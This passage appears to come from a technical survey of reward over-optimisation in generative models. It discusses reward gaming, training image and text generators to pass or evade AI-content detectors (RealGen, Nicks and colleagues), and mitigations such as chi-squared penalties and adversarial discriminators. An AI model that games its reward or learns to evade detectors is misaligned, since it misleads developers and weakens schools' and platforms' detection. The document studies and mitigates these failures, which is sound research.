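A variance is never negative, so optimizing the score harder never lowers it. Quality rises only while the higher-scoring images among the generator's current outputs tend to be better. That can stop being true as training proceeds, because the outputs change.

Suppose a generator's output is 60% ordinary images, 39% good images and 1% images that fool the detector. Their quality is 5, 7 and 2 respectively, and the detector scores them 5, 7 and 9. Before training, the average quality is 5.75 and the average score is 5.82. Training at $\eta=0.5$ raises these averages to 6.09 and 6.39. At $\eta=2$, the average score rises to 8.13 but average quality falls to 4.09, because images that fool the detector now make up 58% of the output. A test before training would have found the detector's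 scores correct for 99% of the images.

A flawed proxy doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount. Such a proxy ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does, so choosing the highest-scoring of many outputs does no systematic harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour worse outputs.

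### Over-optimisation curves

In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments on language models, true reward rose roughly as $\sqrt{K}$ before it declined, where $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a similar design with newer models to test how much extra training data for the proxy reward model helps. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences, and its scores served as the measure of true quality. Proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then picked the answer they scored highest from up to 8,192.

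The highest true reward that each proxy reached grew approximately in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992, so the exact form is uncertain, but both describe slow growth. Their theoretical model also limits the gain in true reward to

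$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among answers and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ is well above $\log(pM)$, further optimisation adds nothing to this limit and risks a decline. If the same holds for detectors, more labelled examples would let developers train against one for longer, but not by much. Aouad and colleagues studied text preferences, so this is only an analogy.

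In *MEND*, Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the aesthetic score alone and tracked several scores that were not used in training. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Updates | Aesthetic score (trained) | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIPScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.16 | 20.62 | −0.49 | 0.239 | −6.58 |
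| 50 | 8.84 | 19.90 | −0.84 | 0.155 | −5.90 |
| 100 | 9.35 | 18.91 | −1.27 | 0.123 | −6.28 |
| 200 | 9.66 | 18.43 | −1.56 | 0.099 | −6.71 |

Three of the held-out scores had already fallen by the first measurement, while HPSv3 rose and then dropped below its starting value. A developer watching only HPSv3 would have seen the problem much later. MEND changes an image only when the gain in reward outweighs the size of the change. This didn't help because MEND measures the gain with the same faulty reward.

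Training on other rewards gave better results. When Saini and colleagues trained on PickScore for 200 updates, most held-out scores kept improving, though slowly after the first 50. When they extended a run on HPSv2.1 from 100 to 200 updates, the HPSv2.1 score rose but the score on its successor, HPSv3, fell.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports a similar failure in FLUX.2 [dev], a much larger model. When the team trained it on preference alone, its reward kept rising. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as the judge, chose the best version from training over the original in only 51% of comparisons when the reward was the team's own preference model, and in 46% when it was PickScore. Both versions lost to the original on faithfulness to the prompt, and did worse on it with further training.

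*ReDiF* (2025) suggests how a generator trained against a fixed detector could develop artifacts that the detector misses. It trains a fast image generator to imitate a slower one, using a reward that compares images with frozen encoders. The reward therefore can't reflect changes that the encoders ignore. When the team continued a run past its planned length, the images acquired structured artifacts that the reward didn't penalise. A frozen detector also misses some kinds of change. Combining several encoders or detectors should help, since a change then goes undetected only if all of them miss it.

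### Training with ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, their prompted flaw detector, to each of their reward settings for Janus-Pro and to T2I-R1, an existing method that combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a question-answering model. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings on WISE without and with ArtifactReward.

| Other rewards | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
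|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 |

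Realism rose in all ten comparisons. The most important case is the 7B model trained on HPS, because HPS alone had lowered its realism. Adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.661, well above the 0.547 the model had before any reward training. Diluting HPS with a second reward may explain part of this gain but not all of it, since adding Grounding DINO instead raised realism only to 0.570.

The aesthetic rating fell by 0.05 to 0.09 in all six runs that included HPS. In the other four, the change ranged from −0.01 to +0.07. This fits Hong and colleagues' explanation that ArtifactReward removes some of the exaggerated colour that HPS encourages. Part of the original aesthetic gain probably came from oversaturation.

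GPT-4o had no role in training and is a different model from the one behind ArtifactReward, so these results are good evidence that a frozen flaw detector can improve images. The gains on other benchmarks vary. LMM4LMM's perception score rose in nine of ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.023. EvalAlign's faithfulness score rose in all ten, by as much as 0.21, but EvalAlign works much like ArtifactReward and may share some of its errors.

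The benchmarks compare finished models from runs of about 3,000 steps, so they don't show whether realism peaked earlier or would have fallen with more training. They also don't show how often the final models produce flaws that ArtifactReward misses, and a developer who has trained on ArtifactReward can no longer use its score to find out.

### Adding a detector's score or using it as a veto

The team that trained FLUX.2 [dev] tested whether it matters how a detector enters the reward. Their detectors looked for garbled text and for unwanted drift towards photorealism. In one version, an image earned extra reward for passing. In the other, a failed check only cancelled any positive preference reward:

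$$\bar z = z - v\max(z,0),$$

where $z$ is the normalised preference reward and $v$ is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A flagged image with a preference reward of 1.2 gets 0, while one with −0.5 keeps −0.5. A clean image gains nothing from passing, so the generator has less reason to look for ways to please the detector.

The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained model's images to the original's. All versions were also trained to follow the prompt faithfully and avoid unrequested content.

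| Use of the detectors | Trained on the team's preference model | Trained on PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Added to the reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |

Adding the detectors' scores did serious harm, and with PickScore it left the model worse than the original. The veto avoided this harm and had narrower benefits, but it didn't improve the overall win rate. Clean text accounted for 9% of the veto model's wins, compared with 3% for the model trained without detectors. The best model, made by averaging the weights of these two, won 66.0% and 62.6% of comparisons.

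Human judgments support the overall method. In blind comparisons by users of the Arena leaderboard, FLUX.2 [dev]'s rating rose from 1133 to 1190 without detectors and to 1202 with the averaged weights. The 12-point difference between the last two ratings is within the margin of error, so it isn't evidence that the detectors helped.

These results seem to conflict with those of Hong and colleagues, who improved their models by adding a detector's score, possibly because ArtifactReward grades many kinds of flaw, whereas the FLUX.2 detectors only check whether two specific faults are present. If 5% of images fail such a check, and the team normalised this score like the others, a failing image's score falls about 4.4 standard deviations below the mean, which can outweigh all its other scores. The team also used only one random seed, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

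### How RealGen trains against detectors

RealGen takes the idea further by making forensic detectors the main reward. Ye and colleagues argue that preference models undervalue candid photographs, which can be realistic without being attractive. They instead rewarded images that detectors took for real, using three scores:

- The semantic reward is the probability that Forensic-Chat answers "real". It looks for visible signs such as greasy skin, malformed hands and unnatural background blur.
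- The feature reward is 1 minus the probability of "fake" from OmniAID, which responds to less visible traces such as abnormal noise.
- The text-alignment reward is a score from Long-CLIP for how well the image matches the prompt, which discourages the generator from ignoring the request.

The three scores have different scales, so Ye and colleagues calculated the GRPO advantage separately for each one and added the results. An image that scores one standard deviation above average on both detectors and one below on text alignment has an advantage of 1. Since the two detectors together outweigh text alignment, training can still favor images that match the prompt less closely but score higher for realism.

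Training had two stages of reinforcement learning. The first trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to rewrite short prompts into detailed ones, while the image generator stayed fixed. The second kept the rewriter fixed and trained the image generator, FLUX.1-dev with LoRA adapters, on the same rewards. Only some of the prompts in the second stage went through the rewriter, so that the generator would also handle short ones. The two stages together took about 230 steps.

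Images are hard to score during this kind of training because random exploration can leave them noisy or blurred. Liu and colleagues describe research showing that reward models can score such noise as if it were fine texture. Ye and colleagues therefore confined random exploration to a few consecutive steps and let the generator complete its normal denoising process for the images to be scored.

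### The evidence that RealGen's images are more realistic

RealGen's scores rose on the two detectors used in training and on the held-out evaluators. All figures in the table are percentages, and higher means more realistic.

| Evaluator | Used in training | FLUX.1-dev | RealGen | RealGen with prompt rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | yes | 40.9 | 70.6 | 80.8 |
| OmniAID | yes | 21.3 | 37.9 | 47.2 |
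| Effort | no | 14.9 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5, single images | no | 43.0 | 92.8 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5, wins against real photographs | no | 12.6 | 43.4 | 50.2 |

Ye and colleagues take the gains on Effort and GPT-5, which were not used in training, as proof that the generator learned realism in general and did not just overfit to its rewards. If it had only exploited quirks of the reward detectors, Forensic-Chat and OmniAID, its scores on the other two evaluators should have risen much less. Its Effort score more than doubled, while its scores on the two reward detectors rose by factors of about 1.7 and 1.8.

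Effort also seems to judge images differently from the two detectors used in training. Its ranking of the 13 competing generators correlates as weakly with OmniAID's (0.09, calculated from the published scores) as with Forensic-Chat's. The gain on Effort is therefore hard to explain by similarities between the detectors, although both correlations are imprecise. The images didn't become less appealing either, as PickScore and HPSv3 hardly changed when prompts weren't rewritten.

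The evidence from GPT-5 is weaker than it looks. The same model provides both the single-image score and the paired comparisons, so if it mistakes a photographic style for realism, both results will be too high. The two measures also differ on the size of the improvement. Google's Nano-Banana won 42.2% of its comparisons with real photographs, almost the same as RealGen's 43.4%, but its single-image score was 73.2 against RealGen's 92.8. GPT-5's instructions for single images direct it to common problem areas, much as Forensic-Chat looks for visible signs, and RealGen may have become especially good at passing that kind of inspection.

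Some of the gain over FLUX.1-dev could come from earlier fine-tuning rather than from the detector reward. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned both the rewriter and the image generator on examples before the reinforcement learning stages, and took most of their training data from a collection of real images. A fairer baseline would be the fine-tuned model before any training on detector scores.

The prompt rewriter also learned to add scenic detail, small imperfections and stock phrases such as "shot on iPhone". That phrase makes the picture look like a casual snapshot, which detectors may associate with real photographs. This could be a genuine improvement for someone who wants a snapshot, but a user who asked for a studio portrait would get the wrong kind of picture. With rewriting, HPSv3 fell from 13.6 to 11.1 and PickScore from 23.6 to 21.8, which may reflect the plainer style or a poorer match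 to the original prompts.

Stock phrases alone can't account for most of the improvement, because RealGen reached 43.4% against real photographs without the rewriter. But the generator was trained on some rewritten prompts and may have learned to produce the same look from ordinary ones.

The run was also short, at 230 steps, though *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that gaming can appear very early when the reward is a check such as GenEval. The evaluators left out of training give some assurance that RealGen had not collapsed by the end, but the published comparisons don't trace its scores through training. They therefore can't show whether its Effort score was still improving or had begun to fall behind its scores on the detectors used in training. The longer runs by Saini and colleagues used preference and aesthetic rewards, so they don't answer this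 for forensic detectors.

Later work has adopted the approach without settling the question. *NormGuard* (2026) lists RealGen among remedies for over-optimisation and describes its rewards as better aligned with photorealism. *PortraitGen* (2026) trains a generator to suppress artifacts in portraits and presents its two new reward models as "both optimization signals and independent evaluation metrics". The reward models may be independent metrics for other generators, but not for the generator trained on them.

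RealGen's images probably became more realistic, since its results on Effort and in the paired comparisons both improved substantially. It is uncertain how much more realistic they became and how much of the improvement came from the detector reward.

### Raising detectability and quality together

RealGen made images look more realistic by making them harder to detect, but quality and detectability can also increase together. In *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*, Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026) trained language models to perform better at their tasks and be easier to detect. They wanted a model's provider to be able to recognise its text without a watermark, because watermarking can make the writing worse.

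Their method, PUPPET, samples five answers to each question and scores them with a detector and a measure of task performance. It combines the two as

$$S = \alpha\, z(S^{\text{Det}}) + (1-\alpha)\, z(S^{\text{Eval}}),$$

where $z$ puts the scores on a common scale and $\alpha$ is normally 0.5. The model then learns to prefer the answer with the highest $S$ to the one with the lowest, through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the OpenAI Detector.

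| Task | Detector AUROC | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers to questions | 0.971 → 1.000 | 22.9 → 25.8 |
| News summaries | 0.928 → 0.998 | 26.5 → 28.0 |
| Essays | 0.870 → 0.993 | 6.77 → 7.19 |

The task score for answers and summaries is ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text. For essays, it is a language model's rating from 0 to 9.

Training a generator on only one score shows that detectability and task performance can change separately. Training on only the detector's score raised AUROC by up to 0.129 but lowered ROUGE-L by up to 1.5 points and the essay rating by up to 0.3. Training on only the task score raised ROUGE-L by up to 3.1 points and the essay rating by up to 0.8, with no reliable gain in detectability. A change in a trained detector's score therefore doesn't show whether quality has changed.

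Some of the improvement in quality could be over-optimisation, because PUPPET trained on the same task measures that Saito and colleagues used to evaluate it. DPO does not prevent this, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes studies in which DPO and related methods also degraded as models moved further from their starting point.

Most of the gain in detectability was specific to the detector used in training. Saito and colleagues trained a model on the OpenAI Detector and tested it with other detectors. Average AUROC on RADAR rose by 1.6 points, compared with 2.2 when they trained on RADAR itself. On MAGE, it fell by 0.7 points, whereas training on MAGE itself raised it by 1.0. Several other detectors already separated the texts almost perfectly, so their scores had little room to rise.

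### The cost to other users of detectors

Schools, publishers and online platforms use detectors to find undisclosed machine-made content. When a developer trains a generator to pass a detector, these users lose some of their ability to recognise that generator's output. RealGen's average "real" score on the detector OmniAID rose from 21% to 47% with prompt rewriting, though these averages don't show how many more images would pass at a given threshold.

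Effort's scores show that the loss extends to detectors that played no part in training. Ye and colleagues present this as evidence of real progress, which it may be for someone who wants realistic pictures. But it also means that switching to another detector may not help much in identifying generated pictures. People may not be able to catch what the detectors miss either, if their judgments would resemble GPT-5's, which split almost evenly between RealGen's images and real photographs.

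Detectors that respond mainly to the trace of FLUX.1-dev's decoder should lose less accuracy, because RealGen's training did not change the decoder, but Ye and colleagues did not report testing this.

For text, developers can also train generators to lower detectors' scores, as Nicks, Mitchell and others showed in 2024. Even without such training, text detection can be weak where mistakes do serious harm. For ordinary Llama-3 essays, the OpenAI Detector had an AUROC of 0.87, yet it caught only 10.5% of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of human essays. Training the generator with PUPPET raised that share to 84.5%. This kind of training takes one to two hours on a single graphics processor, so computing time is not much of an obstacle. But it mainly benefits providers and others who use the same detector. A school that relies on a different one may gain little. For essays, the AUROC of another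 detector, MAGE, fell from 0.894 to 0.877.

A developer who only wants fewer visible flaws can avoid some of this harm by training on a flaw detector such as ArtifactReward instead of a forensic one. This training removes clues that people and some detectors use, such as a sixth finger, but it doesn't reward the generator for hiding the statistical traces that other detectors need.

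## Discriminators that are updated as the generator learns

A frozen detector gives an image the same score no matter how often the generator has learned to produce it. RealGen's forensic detectors and the ArtifactReward score of Hong and colleagues both stayed fixed during training. The main alternative is to keep retraining the detector on the generator's newest outputs, which makes it a discriminator.

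In the earlier example, images that fool a frozen detector grew from 1% to 58% of a generator's output. If the developer then retrained an ideal discriminator with the generator's original outputs as the reference, it would give each of these images a probability of $0.01/(0.01+0.58)$, or 1.7%, of coming from the reference. Nobody would have to label the flaw, because the score is low whenever a kind of image is much more common than in the reference. For the same reason, the discriminator would also give a low score to a rare kind of good image that training had made common.

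### The adversarial game

The idea comes from GANs, in which a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$ train against each other. Their shared objective is

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}[\log(1-D(x))],$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the reference data and $p_G$ that of the generator's outputs. The discriminator raises this quantity by telling the two apart, and the generator lowers it by making outputs that look like the reference data. If both reach their optimum, the two distributions are identical and $D$ is 0.5 for every output.

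A GAN's generator normally learns from the gradient of the discriminator's score, passed back through the image. That doesn't work for sampled sequences such as chords or words, so Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, use the score as a reward and train with reinforcement learning. They describe two difficulties carried over from GANs. A discriminator that learns too quickly gives all the generator's outputs almost the same very low score, so the scores barely distinguish better outputs from worse ones. The reward also changes with every update of the discriminator, so what earned a high reward earlier may earn a low one now.

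GANs are also known for losing diversity. The discriminator is fixed between updates, so the generator gets the most reward by producing only the outputs that currently score highest. If the reference data are half cats and half dogs and the discriminator rates cats slightly higher, the generator drifts towards cats. The next update lowers the score for cats, and the generator may switch to dogs instead of producing both. Updating the generator slowly and retraining the discriminator often reduce this risk, but frequent retraining makes the discriminator more likely to overpower the generator.

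### A bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues give a theoretical reason to penalise a generator for moving away from a reference. Their definition of reward gaming, given earlier, assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation $r$ on the outputs of a base policy. For any policy $\pi$ that never does anything the base policy never does, they prove that

$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})}\right).$$

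The left side is the gain in true reward, in units of $\sigma_{\text{true}}$, the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy. The first term on the right, which a developer can measure during training, is the gain in proxy reward in the corresponding units. The second term is a penalty for distance from the base policy.

The symbol $\mu_\pi$ stands for the occupancy measure of $\pi$, which records how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. For a generator that receives one prompt and returns one image, it is simply the distribution of prompts and images. The chi-squared divergence compares two such distributions:

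$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(x)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(x)}-1\right].$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and grows quickly when rare kinds of image become common. If a kind of image makes up 5% of the base model's output and 50% of the trained model's, and the rest of the output keeps its relative proportions, $\chi^2$ is 4.26. If training removes that kind of image, $\chi^2$ is only 0.05. The penalty is therefore small when a generator stops producing an occasional flaw and large when it starts producing a rare feature often, whether that feature is good or bad.

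The proof splits the standardised proxy reward into $r$ times the standardised true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from one distribution to another changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the first distribution times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The remainder can therefore account for at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the proxy gain, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

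Suppose $r=0.8$ and the proxy reward has risen by 0.4 standard deviations. With $\chi^2=0.25$, the penalty term is 0.3, so the true reward has risen by at least $(0.4-0.3)/0.8 = 0.125$ standard deviations. With $\chi^2=1$, the penalty term is 0.6 and the bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen despite the same rise in proxy reward.

The guarantee is hard to obtain with a weak proxy. By the same inequality, the proxy gain can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the bound is positive only if the policy achieves more than $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the largest gain possible at its distance. This threshold is 71% for $r=0.7$ and 95% for $r=0.3$. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every $r$ between 0 and 1 there are problems in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive. In such cases, training on the bound prevents reward gaming but can't guarantee any improvement.

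### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

The theorem suggests maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, notes that this penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference when the proxy is less reliable. But $\chi^2$ depends on the ratio of two distributions that usually have no explicit formula.

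A discriminator can estimate this ratio, since its ideal log-odds equal the log of the density ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues call their method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). In each round, they collect behaviour from the current policy and from the base policy, and train a discriminator $d(x)$ to tell them apart. If it is accurate, $d(x)$ approximates $\log(\mu_\pi(x)/\mu_{\text{base}}(x))$ and the average of $e^{d(x)}-1$ over the current policy's behaviour approximates $\chi^2$. They then update the policy with PPO on the adjusted reward

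$$R'(x) = R_{\text{proxy}}(x) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,e^{d(x)}.$$

The penalty grows exponentially with the discriminator's output $d$, so it strongly discourages large changes in behaviour but is sensitive to errors in $d$. Behaviour that has become 10 times as common as under the base policy has $d=2.3$ and a penalty 10 times that of unchanged behaviour. If the discriminator wrongly outputs $d=10$, the factor is about 22,000. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit the size of the penalty and leave out the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate $\chi^2$. Without the limit, numerical errors stopped training, but making the limit 10 times larger or smaller changed the results little.

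### Experiments with the chi-squared penalty

Four of their five test environments needed a discriminator: a traffic simulator, a simulator of pandemic lockdown policy, a simulator of insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid world, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

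| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy reward, $\chi^2$ penalty with discriminator | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

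Training without a penalty led to severe reward gaming in every environment. Training with the discriminator prevented the gaming and improved on the base policy each time, although in the pandemic simulator the improvement was only about a tenth of that from training on the true reward.

For insulin dosing, the KL penalty on actions prevented most of the loss from gaming, but the resulting policy was no better than the base policy. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its individual actions, but the shortfall adds up and the patient's glucose eventually leaves the healthy range. The discriminator takes the resulting glucose levels as input, so it can detect the change.

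These figures are for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by comparing true rewards. A developer who could measure true reward that easily would have little need for a proxy. Results can depend heavily on the penalty strength. In the traffic simulator, a coefficient of 0.00004 gave the −1.15 thousand in the table, but 0.00001 gave −54.35 thousand, nearly as bad as no penalty. The formula for $\lambda$ helps only if the developer knows $r$, which requires some ratings of the true quality of the base policy's outputs.

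The fifth environment is closest to ordinary generator training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters using a small reward model, and measured the true reward with a much larger one. They didn't need a discriminator, because a language model can compute the probability of its own answers. The true reward was 16.37 for the base model, 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a $\chi^2$ penalty.

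The two penalties differed more clearly in reliability. For the five models trained with the $\chi^2$ penalty, GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's between 52.0% and 54.0% of the time. With the KL penalty, the range was 11.9% to 53.8%, because one run gamed the reward.

The theorem also applies to image generators, but the experiments don't show whether a discriminator can estimate the divergence well enough for images. In the insulin simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the discriminator's output with the exact log ratio and found a close match. A photograph-sized image can vary in far more ways than a patient's glucose record, and there is no exact log ratio to compare against.

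### The starting model or real data as the reference

ORPO's discriminator compares the current policy with a trusted starting policy. It is never trained on real data such as photographs, so it can't measure whether outputs look real. If a base model gives 5% of its people six fingers and the trained model does the same, an ideal ORPO discriminator would not detect a difference, although a flaw detector would flag six-fingered hands from either model. A discriminator trained against photographs would penalise six-fingered hands from the start, along with every other difference between the generator's images and photographs.

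When the reference is the starting model, the theorem limits how much worse than that model the trained one can become. This limit is useful only if the starting model is acceptable, so the developer has to trust that model. The penalty can also discourage better outputs that the starting model rarely produced.

The same theorem guarantees little when real photographs are the reference, because generated images are usually easy to distinguish from photographs and the divergence is therefore large from the start. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.86, and therefore a $\chi^2$ of at least $0.86/0.14$, or about 6. With $r=0.7$, the proxy would have to rate the generated images about 1.8 standard deviations above real ones before the theorem guaranteed anything. A discriminator trained on real data may still improve a generator, but the evidence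 for that has to come from experiments.

### A discriminator for musical accompaniment

Wu and colleagues trained a model to play chords along with a live melody, choosing each chord without access to the notes that come next. They trained it first on existing songs, then with a coherence reward from models that score how well chords fit a melody, and penalties for faults such as long silences and repeating a chord more than four times in a row. The reward training made the harmony fit better, but the model ended up playing a few simple chords that fit almost any melody, even with a KL penalty.

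Their remedy, Generative Adversarial Post-Training (GAPT), adds a discriminator that learns to tell the model's chord sequences from those in the song collections. Here the reference is real data. If $D(y)$ is the estimated probability that chord sequence $y$ comes from the collections, the added reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(y) = -\log(1-D(y)).$$

A sequence with $D=0.5$ earns 0.69 and one with $D=0.9$ earns 2.30.

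To keep the discriminator from becoming too strong, Wu and colleagues limited how often they updated it. For the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, they updated it once for every five updates of the chord model. After that, they updated it only when the average added reward over the last three steps exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.63. The discriminator then stayed frozen until the chord model fooled it fairly often. It received 40 updates in the first phase and 27 in the remaining 800 steps.

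The table shows results on melodies from the test set. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord being played. Diversity is the Vendi score, the effective number of different sequences. ReaLchords is an earlier system trained on similar coherence rewards.

| System | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 |
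| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Human-made chords | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. Over three training runs, diversity averaged 25.5 with it and 20.9 without it, a difference several times the variation between runs. The gain in harmony was only about as large as that variation, so it may be due to chance. On a song collection left out of training, the discriminator raised diversity from 8.0 to 11.3, close to the 11.0 of the human-made chords. When Wu and colleagues replaced PPO with a version of GRPO, adding the discriminator raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6. The Vendi score used to measure diversity relies on a chord encoder taken from one of the reward models, so it isn't fully independent of the training.

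Twelve experienced musicians then played with three unlabelled systems: the model before reward training, ReaLchords and GAPT. With each one they played a fixed melody, improvised through a change of key and improvised freely, then rated the system on a five-point scale. GAPT had the highest average ratings for how well its harmony matched, how quickly it adapted and how much control the musicians felt they had. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for adaptation speed and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords "keeps giving me the same two chords".

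This is rare evidence from people that an updated discriminator can accompany a better result, but the trial didn't isolate the discriminator's effect. ReaLchords was trained on one song collection instead of GAPT's three, and without GAPT's training term that encourages varied choices. The musicians never played with the version of GAPT that differed only in having no discriminator.

### Gaming that the discriminator did not stop

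The chord model's discriminator depended on the other parts of the reward. When Wu and colleagues doubled the discriminator's weight, harmony fell from 0.497 to 0.456 and diversity didn't improve. The discriminator receives only the chords, so it can give a high score to chords that don't fit the melody.

A version that received both melody and chords did worse, with a harmony of 0.467 and a diversity of 23.5, although it should have closed this gap. Wu and colleagues suspect that it memorised particular pairs from the song collections. Giving a discriminator the prompt as well as the output, so that it can in principle detect mismatches, may therefore require much more reference data.

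When the rule-based penalties were removed, the model began to produce invalid sequences that didn't follow the format for starting and holding a chord. Such sequences never occur in the song collections, so they should have been easy for a discriminator to recognise. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences brought back sensible music, with a harmony of 0.488.

The shape of the added reward may explain this failure, though Wu and colleagues didn't test this. Since $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, the lowest reward the discriminator can give is zero. A generator that gains 2 points of coherence by producing nonsense and loses 0.7 points of realism still increases its total reward. A reward of $\log D$ has no lower limit, so it could outweigh any fixed gain, but it would also make the discriminator's mistakes more harmful.

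### Retraining the reward model itself

A developer can also turn the reward model into the discriminator. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with PickScore while training Stable Diffusion 3. Their method, Adv-GRPO, compares the average score of the generated images with that of a set of reference images. If the generated images score higher, Mao and colleagues take this as a sign of possible gaming and retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image network to score the references higher.

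Adv-GRPO's final PickScore was 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 that Flow-GRPO reached with a fixed reward, and well above the original model's 21.70. Mao and colleagues had 12 evaluators compare images for 100 prompts, with three judgments for each pair. Despite the similar scores, Adv-GRPO's images won 70.0% of the comparisons with Flow-GRPO's on image quality, which included freedom from artifacts and distortions.

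Retraining didn't remove the problem completely. Against the original model, Adv-GRPO won 72.6% of comparisons on aesthetics but still lost some image quality, which Mao and colleagues attribute to a remaining bias in PickScore. They also report that the generated images outscored the references throughout training. If that applies to the retrained PickScore, the pattern they treat as a warning sign persisted despite the retraining.

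The comparison also used a weak baseline. The Flow-GRPO model in the human tests seems to have had no KL penalty, since a separate version with one reached a PickScore of only 21.84. Mao and colleagues say that the version with the penalty produced worse-looking images than Adv-GRPO, but they give no human win rate for it.

Another win rate against Flow-GRPO, 85.3% on aesthetics, isn't evidence for updating the discriminator, because it comes from training on text accuracy. The text-reading reward follows a fixed rule, so it couldn't be retrained in the same way. It was instead combined with a score from a frozen CLIP model for how closely each image resembled the reference images.

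In a third setting, Mao and colleagues replaced PickScore with a small classifier, built on the frozen vision network DINOv2 and trained to separate references from generated images. They updated the classifier 10 times for every generator update, while the music discriminator was updated once for every five updates of the chord model. A small classifier on frozen features probably has less capacity to overpower the generator. The resulting generator beat the original on aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons and beat Flow-GRPO trained with PickScore on quality in 93.5%.

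### References made by another generator

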